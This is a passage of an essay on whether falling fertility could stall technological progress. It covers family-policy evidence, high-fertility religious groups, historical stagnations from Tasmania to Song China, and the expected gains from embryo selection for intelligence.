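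Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern societies make it hard to have a third child and easy to have none, because they are built around large organizations and formal qualifications. Small changes in behaviour also have large effects, because people can't have fractions of a child. If ten women have 18 children, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3 when five of the women have one child fewer. It would rise by the same amount if something led five of them to have one more.

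*New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reposts a forecast that fertility will rebound slightly as women who postponed births catch up, but not by much more unless society changes greatly. The forecast is for fertility rates near 1 birth per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. This is a best guess, and AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter all of it.

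### What family policy has achieved

Between 1986 and 2015, the number of countries with policies to raise birth rates grew from 19 to 55. In the best-studied cases, financial incentives raised births, but not by enough to bring fertility back to replacement.

Spain paid parents 2,500 euros for each new baby from 2007 to 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová's *Cash Transfers and Fertility* (2023) found that births rose by about 3 percent when the payment began and fell by about 6 percent after it ended. Quebec paid up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third or later child between 1988 and 1997. Kevin Milligan's *Subsidizing the Stork* (2005) found that births rose by about a quarter among families who qualified for the full amount.

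A country at 1.6 children per woman needs a rise of 31 percent to reach 2.1. An effect as large as Spain's would raise it to between 1.65 and 1.7. Quebec's largest effect would raise it only to 2.0, even if every family in the country responded that strongly.

The lasting effects may be smaller than these figures, because a payment can persuade parents to have a child sooner without having more in total. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude that policies can change annual fertility a lot but hardly affect how many children women have over their lives. In the 1980s, for example, Sweden let parents keep their earlier, higher leave pay if they had the next child soon after the last. Annual fertility rose from 1.6 to 2.1 by 1990, then fell to 1.5 by the end of the 1990s, while the number of children women had over their lives stayed at about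 two.

Hungary's government says it spends around 5 percent of national income on families, through tax exemptions, loans and housing grants. Annual fertility rose from about 1.2 births per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but was back below 1.4 by 2024. It will take another two decades to learn how many of the extra births would have happened later anyway.

This record shows that modest incentives have modest effects, but it is weaker evidence about what a very large one would do. Raising a child costs a family many times what Spain or Quebec paid, and no government has offered to cover most of that cost, including the parent's lost earnings. Fernández-Villaverde likewise thinks marginal changes won't be enough, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*. A country with a shrinking population would have more reason to try something bigger, but it would also have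 more pensions to pay and fewer workers to tax.

### Groups that still have large families

Fertility might recover without a policy to raise it or a change of mind among people who now have small families, because some groups still have many children. If their children do the same, these groups will make up a growing share of the population. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that rejects much modern technology, have about six children per woman, and Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have about 6.5. There are now more than 400,000 Amish, and their number has been doubling about every 20 years. At that pace there would be a billion in roughly 225 years.

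Children can leave, however. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, model a population with a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. If nobody joins the high-fertility type from outside, it grows only when

p × F > 1

where F is the number of daughters per woman who survive to adulthood and p is the share of them who keep their parents' way of life. With p at 85 percent, a group needs about 2.5 children per woman to grow, and with p at 50 percent it needs 4.2.

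Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which women of the high type have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters stay that type. Women of the low type have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those switch to the high type. Parents and children would have clearly similar family sizes, yet the population would shrink. That disproves the claim that transmission alone guarantees growth. But the population would shrink by only about 1.3 percent per generation, taking some 1,500 years to halve, and it would grow if slightly more than 81 percent of the high type's daughters stayed that type.

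The Amish are far from that boundary. Estimates of how many children leave vary, but about 15 percent is typical for both the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox. With six children per woman and 15 percent leaving, a group grows about 2.4-fold each generation. So departures at this rate slow these groups' growth without stopping it. For the growth to stop, their fertility would have to fall or far more children would have to leave.

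Fertility has fallen in almost every large group that once had big families. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries and found that in all but two, women were having fewer children by age 30 than earlier generations had. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by religion, region, education and whether they lived in a town, and found a decline in all 16. In the United States, women who attended religious services had more children than others, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

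These are broad categories of people who live among everyone else, and they may be a poor guide to communities that keep themselves apart. But fertility has also fallen quickly in religious populations with strong institutions of their own. In Catholic Quebec, it fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to fewer than two by the early 1970s, and in Utah, known for its large Mormon families, it is now about 1.8. Ultra-Orthodox fertility has already slipped from about 7.5 in the early 2000s. If a group's fertility fell to three and 30 percent of its children left, the group would only just replace itself.

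Growing large could itself weaken such a group. Geruso and Spears ask how the social pressure that holds a small community together would work among hundreds of millions of people, and where they would all live without changing their ways. Even now, not all Amish can farm. Both groups also depend on outsiders for hospitals, markets and, in Israel, public money for families, and there would be fewer outsiders to provide them.

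At least one high-fertility group will probably keep its high fertility, and one is enough to raise world population eventually. But the process is slow. Geruso and Spears cite simulations by Warren in which a small high-fertility population has only a modest effect on world population by 2300 and takes about seven centuries to have a major one. The Amish would have a major effect much sooner if they kept growing at their present rate, but no group that large has ever sustained such growth.

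### Inherited tendencies towards larger families

People might also inherit a tendency to have more children without belonging to any particular group. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) replaces the UN's long-run average with a model in which fertility is partly heritable. In the model, children from large families make up a larger share of each generation and tend to have more children themselves, so average fertility rises and the world population keeps growing.

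The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* explains that the model rests on the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how fast selection changes a trait:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among all adults and its average among parents, counting each parent once for every child. Geruso and Spears illustrate US-level fertility with nine women, of whom one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. The average woman has 1.67 children, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.07 children, because larger families contain more of the children. The differential is therefore 0.4. If heritability were 0.2, fertility would rise by 0.08 per generation and take about 160 years to reach 2.1. Real family sizes vary more, so selection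 could work perhaps twice as fast.

The argument's weakness is that it requires everything else to stay the same. World fertility has fallen by nearly two children per woman in fifty years, far more than an upward push of 0.1 or 0.2 per generation could offset. Arenberg and colleagues object that the model leaves out changes in how many children people want, so fertility in rich countries can only rise in it, whereas actual fertility there has mostly fallen for half a century. They also cite Vogl, who found that in populations with fertility below three, differences in family size between parents raise average fertility by only about 4 percent. Even if that gain compounded every generation, fertility would take about seven generations to rise from 1.6 to 2.1.

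An earlier version of the argument has failed a short-term test. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that the rise in rich countries' fertility at the time was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Most of that rise has since disappeared. Ten or fifteen years is too short to rule out selection over centuries, but the episode shows how easily a change in the timing of births can be mistaken for evolution. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one of the two economists who developed the 2018 model agreed that whether heritability would lift fertility above replacement is a fair question, and called for more research on how heritability interacts with culture.

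Selection still has an advantage in the long run, because fertility can't fall below zero and so the changes that lowered it can't keep lowering it forever, while selection continues as long as family size varies and children partly take after their parents in how many children they have. Selection also favours whatever makes people want children under modern conditions, including easy access to contraception. This makes a recovery within a thousand years much more likely than one within two hundred. Before fertility recovers, the population could fall by 90 percent or more.

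### Whether the new population would do research

Robin Hanson doubts that a population regrown from insular groups would take up research again. How these groups keep their members partly supports his view. Amish children normally leave school at about 14, and most ultra-Orthodox boys in Israel study little mathematics or science after primary school. More schooling would prepare them for research but would also make it easier to leave the group, so the groups that keep the most children may be those that prepare them least for research.

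The children who leave could supply the researchers instead. For example, a group might average six children per woman and lose 15 percent of them to a surrounding population that averages 1.5 children per woman. Without new arrivals, the outside population would shrink by 29 percent each generation. Once the group is about two-thirds as large as the outside population, the arrivals make up for that loss, and the outside population starts to grow again. Outsiders eventually settle at a fifth of the total. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be 2 billion, more than live in today's rich countries.

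People who leave the group are often poorly educated, but their children need not be. Many Jewish scientists of the early 20th century came from families that had left traditional religious communities only a generation or two earlier. But the calculation depends on the group letting people leave and tolerating a society outside it that does research. A group that made up four-fifths of the population could win elections, decide what schools teach and cut off public money for science.

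Hanson's doubt applies less to the kind of recovery that Collins and Page describe. People with an inherited wish for larger families would be spread through ordinary society, go to the same schools as everyone else and have no particular reason to reject new technology. Raising more children might leave them less time for research, but the resulting population would probably do roughly as much research per person as today's. This population would also take longer to appear than one descended from a group that already has six children per woman.

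## Past stagnations and how they ended

Many societies have gone centuries with little technical progress, and some may have lost techniques they once had. None of these episodes covered the whole world, but they are the only direct evidence of how a stagnant society starts to progress again.

### Tasmania after its isolation

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Rising seas covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand Tasmanians apparently had no further contact with outsiders until Europeans arrived. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that their technology declined during this isolation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found a ratio of stone to bone tools of 3 to 1 from 7,000 years ago and 15 to 1 from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans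 came, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears, though Tasmanians may never have had some of these additional tools.

In Henrich's model, each generation copies its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a large group is more likely to include one of those. If a typical copy falls short by an amount a, and copies vary by an amount b, Henrich's assumptions imply that a skill lasts only in groups larger than about

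N = e^(a/b − 0.58)

A skill with a/b at 7 needs about 600 learners, and one with a/b at 9 needs about 4,500. A population as small as Tasmania's could therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping or improving simpler ones.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They find firm evidence that Tasmanians gave up only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which takes little skill to make. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill in models where people learn only from their parents.

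Tasmania's isolation ended when British colonists settled the island in 1803. Within a few decades, violence, disease and forced removal had killed most of the Aboriginal population, although Aboriginal Tasmanians still live there today. According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a smaller group on nearby Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier, for unknown reasons.

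### A natural experiment in population and technology

Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions started with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area, the largest region had the most inventors and should have progressed fastest. In 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, the regions' technology ranked by land area, as Kremer's theory predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then the hunter-gatherers of Australia, and finally Tasmania. The chance of getting this order by luck is 1 in 24.

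| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.031 |

The model predicts population density well for Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. Four regions are also too few to rule out other explanations. The Old World had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, for example, which would have helped it even with fewer inventors.

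Tests of whether larger populations have better tools give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that also accounted for another possible cause, such as a risky environment. Only two of them supported the link, both in societies that produced their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that the larger of 40 farming and herding groups had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortage predicts toolkits better than population density does.

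An experiment with paper planes even found that having more people to learn from hindered improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over successive rounds when people could study one earlier participant's plane, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because they then had too much to remember.

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that larger societies may have better tools because they support more specialists. If so, Henrich's theory is weaker, but a shrinking world population is still a worry because modern research depends on specialists. The fear that a smaller population would forget what it knows has less support, since the evidence from Tasmania is disputed and a literate society can keep knowledge in books even when nobody is using it.

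### The Greek and Roman world

Greek science advanced fastest between about 300 and 100 BC, the time of Euclid, Archimedes and the engineer Ctesibius, who built pumps and water clocks. The Antikythera mechanism, a bronze model of the motions of the sun and moon, dates from the second or first century BC. No other surviving device has gearing as elaborate until the astronomical clocks of the 14th century. After Ptolemy and Galen in the second century AD, scholars mostly wrote summaries and commentaries.

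The Roman economy peaked later. McConnell and colleagues, in *Lead Pollution Recorded in Greenland Ice* (2018), measured lead that had drifted to the Arctic from Roman smelters. Emissions were high for the first two centuries of the empire, dropped around the time of a plague that began in 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years. Lead emissions mainly reflect silver production, so they are only indirect evidence about technology. But Kremer's figures also show Europe's population falling from 36 million in 200 to 26 million in 600.

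In 1965, the historian Moses Finley blamed ancient technical stagnation on slavery and landowners' contempt for manual work, which he argued left nobody with much reason to improve production. Andrew Wilson's *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* (2002) disputes this. Romans used water power widely, as at Barbegal in southern France, where 16 waterwheels drove a flour mill. If Wilson is right, plague, invasion and civil war explain Rome's economic decline better than any dislike of machines.

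Western Europe recovered gradually between about 800 and 1300. Heavy ploughs, horse collars and mills raised output, and the population grew to 79 million. Europeans also adopted inventions from elsewhere, including papermaking, the compass and decimal numerals. Scholars in 12th-century Toledo translated Greek scientific works from Arabic into Latin.

The centuries after 200 were also the closest the world has come to a general standstill in recorded history. China's population fell from 63 million to 50 million by 600, while India's rose from 41 million to 53 million. Even then, Indian mathematicians developed decimal notation with a zero, and by about the seventh century Chinese printers were carving woodblocks.

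### The Islamic world

Scientists in the Islamic world led most fields between about 800 and 1100. Al-Khwarizmi wrote the book that gave algebra its name, and Ibn al-Haytham tested theories of vision by experiment. In the traditional account, this period ended with the theologian al-Ghazali's attack on the philosophers in 1095 or with the Mongols' destruction of Baghdad in 1258.

Eric Chaney's *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (2016) supports an early date for the decline of Islamic science. Chaney found that scientific writing declined in the 11th and 12th centuries and linked this to the growing political power of religious leaders, who spread colleges devoted mainly to religious law.

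George Saliba disagrees in *Islamic Science and the Making of the European Renaissance* (2007), pointing out that some of the best astronomy came later. The Mongol ruler who sacked Baghdad paid for a major observatory at Maragha the following year, and Copernicus used mathematical devices that astronomers there and in Damascus had developed. Saliba dates the decline to the 16th century and regards it as mostly relative, because European science was growing with the wealth of the Americas. Both accounts could be partly right, since a shrinking scientific community can still produce excellent astronomers.

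European technology, often adopted under military pressure, ended the slowdown. The first Ottoman press for Turkish books opened in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. In 1826, Egypt's ruler began sending groups of students to Paris, mainly to learn skills that would strengthen his army and state.

### China after the Song

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese inventors developed gunpowder weapons, movable type and the magnetic compass for navigation. Ironmasters smelted with coke some six centuries before the English did. In the 1090s, the official Su Song completed a water-driven astronomical clock about 12 metres high. Invaders carried it off in 1127, and the court tried to rebuild it but failed. In 1313, a Chinese author described a water-powered machine for spinning hemp, which also later went out of use.

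The historian Mark Elvin proposed an economic explanation for China's stagnation in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). He argued that farming was already so productive that the population grew to the limit of the land. This left labour cheap and materials expensive, so few people would have profited from a labour-saving machine. Others blame the civil service examinations, which rewarded knowledge of the classics, or the lack of serious rivals to the later empire.

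China is the clearest evidence that a growing population isn't enough to end stagnation. By Kremer's figures, China's population quadrupled from 81 million in 1400 to 330 million in 1800 without starting an industrial revolution. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018) estimates that income per person fell during the last part of that period.

Revisionists such as Kenneth Pomeranz reply that the richest parts of China kept pace with the richest parts of Europe until the 18th century, so there was no long stagnation to explain. Either way, steam power and modern industry came to China from abroad. The Chinese government began building Western-style arsenals in the 1860s, after losing two wars to European powers, but rapid and lasting growth began only after 1978.

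### Temporary bursts of growth

The sociologist Jack Goldstone thinks "stagnation" is a misleading name for most of this history. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he uses "efflorescence" for a burst of invention and trade that raises both population and living standards for a few decades. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. Growth stops once the new methods have spread, but people usually keep what they have gained.

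Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, reports that income per person in Holland's national accounts rose 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, as the Dutch improved their ships, drained land and burned peat for energy. In the first years of the 19th century, it was only 4.4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

The weakness of the idea is that nobody can tell an efflorescence from lasting growth until the growth ends. Modern growth could itself be a very long efflorescence, though it has already lasted more than two centuries instead of a few decades. If so, incomes would level off without losing their gains, much as they do in Jones's model.

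### When steady growth began in England

Goldstone dates sustained growth in income per person to after 1800, but technology had been improving before then. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimate that productivity in England did not grow between 1250 and 1590. It then grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

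One way to date the end of England's stagnation is to compare wages with population. When land is fixed and technology doesn't change, more workers means lower wages. Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved much in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together.

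The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, which is doubtful for a period that began with serfdom. Building workers' wages are also a poor measure of improvements such as printed books.

The two dates are compatible because population growth held wages down while technology improved. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that the causes must predate the civil war of the 1640s and the constitutional changes of 1688. They suggest the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and wider literacy, and the expansion of trade.

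Growth of 2 percent per decade is about 0.2 percent a year, too slow for most people living through it to notice. A future recovery might begin just as slowly and continue for a century before anyone was sure that stagnation had ended.

### Why progress moved between societies

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's Law. In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (1994), he argues that it holds because people who stand to lose from an invention use politics to suppress it. For example, a guild might get a machine banned. The longer a society lasts, the more chances such groups have to succeed.

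Competition between states limits their power. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), Mokyr writes that European rulers had to fear that a rival would adopt an idea they rejected, or that inventors they treated badly would leave. Large closed empires such as China and Russia had less to fear and could not stay creative for long. Progress in Europe continued because whenever one country fell behind, another took the lead, as Holland did after Italy and Britain did after Holland.

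Having more independent societies makes it less likely that all of them stagnate at once. If, for illustration, each society is creative a fifth of the time, a single society makes no progress 80 percent of the time. With ten independent societies, the chance that none is creative at a given moment is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. With twenty, it is about 1 percent.

Song China fits Mokyr's account because it had powerful enemies to the north, whereas the later empire dominated its neighbours for long periods. But division isn't enough to prevent stagnation. The Islamic world had rival states for most of its history, including the centuries when its science declined. Rivalry also destroys wealth, and part of Holland's boom came from the wars that ruined Antwerp.

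### Which endings would be available to a stagnant world

| Case | Slow period | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | About 10,000 years ago to 1803 | Conquest by people with newer technology |
| Western Europe after Rome | About 200 to 800 or later | Population growth, borrowed ideas and rival states |
| Islamic world | From 1100 or 1500 to the 1800s | Foreign technology, adopted under military pressure |
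| China after the Song | About 1300 to the 1860s or later | Foreign technology, adopted under military pressure |
| England | 1250 or earlier to 1600 | Disputed, but rivalry, trade and printing probably helped |

Ideas from outside helped end most of these stagnations. Japan's rulers, for example, closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s, and it stayed closed until American warships arrived in 1853. A world that had stagnated everywhere would have no outside source of new ideas. Old books could help people recover lost knowledge, as they did in Toledo, but not go beyond what earlier generations knew. The closest substitute for outside ideas would be AI that could do research.

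Ideas can also come from contact between groups within the same world. In the model from *Greater than the sum of its parts*, populations that developed separately produce further inventions when migrants bring their techniques together. A world that already shares its research online has fewer separate traditions to combine.

Political competition would still exist in a stagnant future, unless a world government or a controlling AI suppressed it, but one country could achieve less than England did. England had only about 1 percent of the world's people in 1700, and it could transform technology because important inventions still took little research. Suppose a country with 5 percent of the world's researchers expanded its research tenfold. World research would rise by 45 percent, raising technology growth from 0.1 percent a year to about 0.15 percent. If population fell by 1 percent a year,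 the decline would cancel the increase in research after 37 years. An alliance of large countries could do more, but each would be tempted to copy the results and let the others pay.

Of the ways past stagnations ended, population growth has changed the most. In the past, better technology fed more people and higher wages led to more births, so a population usually recovered from a disaster without anyone planning it. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England took more than a century to regain half the population lost to a plague. In rich countries today, higher incomes no longer bring fertility back to replacement. Even if the population recovered in some other way, China's experience suggests that more people would not be enough without a reason to invent.

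### Whether a single global culture would prolong stagnation

MacAskill thinks one country is enough to restart progress, so stagnation would last longest if every country discouraged progress, which is why he worries about a single global culture. He adds that modern secular culture has already made some religious groups with large families more like everyone else. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland replies that cultures are still fairly diverse and doubts they would become uniform and stay that way for millennia.

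History supports Lifland on the longest periods. No government has ever ruled the world, and even China split into rival states for centuries at a time. But shared ideas can last longer than the governments that promote them. From 1313 to 1905, candidates for the Chinese civil service studied the same official commentaries on Confucius under three different dynasties, two of them founded by foreign conquerors. So a few centuries of global agreement would be less surprising than a few thousand years of it.

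Lifland also argues, less convincingly, that a stagnant world would have weaker tools for enforcing uniformity. It would lack the inventions that further progress would have brought, but it would still have cameras, mass media and the internet, which no past empire had.

Stagnation can also last among countries that differ in some ways. They can keep different languages, religions and governments and still all have small families, as the fall in fertility across most of the world suggests. Mokyr's argument depends on whether societies make different choices about children and research. In the earlier illustration, if the twenty countries made those choices so similarly that they behaved like two, the chance that none was creative at a given moment would rise from 1 percent to 64 percent.

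Diversity also achieves little when every group is small. Aboriginal Australians spoke more than 200 languages and lived in many independent societies, yet they progressed much more slowly than the Old World for ten thousand years. A stagnant future would have far more people, as well as writing and modern science, but the society that restarted progress would still have to be large as well as different from the others.

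## Embryo selection and genetic enhancement as remedies

A country that couldn't raise its birth rate might try to get more research out of the children it does have. For example, couples could produce several embryos and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. This would raise the average child's ability only slightly, but a small rise in the average produces a much larger rise in the number of exceptionally able people.

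### How embryo selection works

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilize them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. Clinics have done this for over two decades to avoid serious diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants each affect it very slightly.

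Researchers look for these variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score counts the variants that a person carries, giving more weight to those with a stronger link to the trait. R² is the share of the variance in the trait that the score predicts, so a score with an R² of 0.10 accounts for 10 percent of the variance in IQ. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

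gain = k × σ × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and k is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For five embryos k is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. The formula divides R² by two because a couple can choose only among their own embryos, whose genetic variance is half that of the population.

If a genetic predictor of IQ has an R² of 0.10, the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points. The highest of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, a gain of about 5 points.

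Scores usually predict less well within families than their R² in the general population suggests. Parents with high-scoring genes may also provide more books or better schools, which helps the score predict differences between families. A couple's embryos all have the same parents, so this doesn't help in choosing between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an R² of 4.9 percent for current scores for IQ, and says scores of this kind could reach at most 14 percent within families.

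| R² | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (current scores) | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 10% (example above) | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| 14% (estimated limit within families) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

Selecting from a thousand embryos yields only about twice the gain of selecting from ten, because improvements on the best embryo so far become rarer and smaller.

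### Why the published estimates differ

The bottom row matches the best-known early estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points on average. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos from the same couple, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5.

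Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score with an R² of 4.3 percent. In their simulations, selecting from ten embryos raised IQ by about 3 points, and selecting from five, the typical number in a round of IVF, raised it by about 2.5. They attribute Shulman and Bostrom's larger figure to assuming that a score could capture all of the genetic influence on IQ. They expected the gain from ten embryos to reach about 7 points at most once studies included ten million people.

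Karavani and colleagues also tested their method on the heights of adults from 28 large families, treating the siblings in each family as if they were embryos from one round of IVF. The average gain was close to the prediction, but results varied widely between families. The sibling with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. A couple therefore can't count on the average gain, although a country where many couples selected embryos could.

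Real IVF patients would gain less than these figures because some embryos don't survive freezing, fail to implant or are lost before birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on the scores available in 2016, estimated a gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos before these losses. Using records from two groups of patients, it estimated a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points after them.

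### The effect on rare talent

About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose from 100 to 105 and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 260 would be above 145, or 2.8 times as many.

If all research depended on people with IQs above 145 and every couple used selection, this 2.8-fold increase would offset about 90 years of decline in a population that halves every 60 years. The true figure would be nearer 80, because selection slightly narrows the spread of IQ. With β = 3 and λ = 1, the same increase would keep technology growing by 1 percent a year for about 25 years. If the increase came just as the population began to shrink, final income in Charles Jones's formula would be 2.0 times today's level instead of 1.5 times.

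Both assumptions are generous. Many good scientists have IQs below 145, and people with high IQs don't necessarily have curiosity, persistence or a job in a laboratory. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also calls it unlikely that more than about 10 percent of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because it requires IVF. The table leaves out the narrower spread and shows how the offset changes under other assumptions.

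| Average gain | Who does the research | Share of births using selection | Increase in that group | Years of decline offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | People above 145 | 100% | 2.8-fold | 90 |
| 3.6 points | People above 145 | 100% | 2.1-fold | 66 |
| 5 points | People above 130 | 100% | 2.1-fold | 64 |
| 5 points | People above 115 | 100% | 1.6-fold | 40 |
| 5 points | People above 145 | 10% | 1.2-fold | 15 |
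| 0.5 points | People above 145 | 100% | 1.1-fold | 9 |

### Embryo selection in 2025 and 2026

Companies already sell IQ predictions for embryos. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was charging up to 50,000 dollars to test as many as 100 embryos. The company told couples to expect a gain of more than 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The formula implies that a gain of 6 points requires an R² of about 13.5 percent, which is close to the estimated limit within families. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics began selling a service that includes IQ predictions for about 6,000 dollars.

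Independent reviewers are much more cautious. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, says that polygenic screening is not standard care at fertility clinics and that professional societies have warned it is not ready to be. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and says that most of the data come from models rather than clinical results. The first child chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so no one can compare such children's adult abilities with the predictions until the 2040s.

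*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (September 2026) applied polygenic scores for breast cancer to real embryos. Choosing by score instead of by the usual quality grading typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points. The study did not examine IQ, but the small differences between a couple's embryos limit selection for any trait.

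Laws on embryo selection differ widely between countries. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, the United States did not regulate which traits couples could select for. Much of Europe allowed embryo testing only when the risk of serious disease was high, and China and Israel did not permit selection for traits. National bans are hard to enforce when a couple can send genetic data abroad. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' data and paying an American company, Herasight, to rank the embryos, including by predicted IQ.

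### Making eggs from other cells

Couples could choose from far more embryos if laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into eggs. Shulman and Bostrom thought this technology could turn a modest method into one capable of very large changes. It would make possible iterated embryo selection, which fits several generations of selection into the time it normally takes to raise one child. A laboratory would

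1. choose the embryos with the highest scores,
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less,
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos,
4. repeat the process until the changes added up to a large gain.

In iterated embryo selection, only embryos from the final round would become children. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need to start with many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* notes that the method could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a short time.

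Scientists have made eggs from mouse stem cells and used them to produce healthy young, but nobody has done this in humans. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and getting the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9 percent developed for around six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method wouldn't provide hundreds of embryos even if it worked.

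If progress slowed before scientists solved these problems, the remaining researchers might need much longer. Ordinary embryo selection doesn't carry this risk because it already exists. Reliable artificial eggs might also raise the number of births by letting women have genetically related children at later ages.

### Gene editing and cloning

Gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo directly, so its effect doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Raising intelligence would be much harder, because each variant adds very little and a polygenic score often identifies a stretch of DNA without showing which variant in it has the effect. Hundreds of edits might be necessary, and each one could damage the embryo. In May 2025, three international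 organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children could inherit.

Cloning doesn't require knowing which genes matter, because it copies a whole genome. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, whose institute in Shanghai cloned monkeys, said in 2018 that there was technically no barrier to cloning people. But the team had transferred 79 embryos to surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys, so human cloning would probably involve many failed pregnancies.

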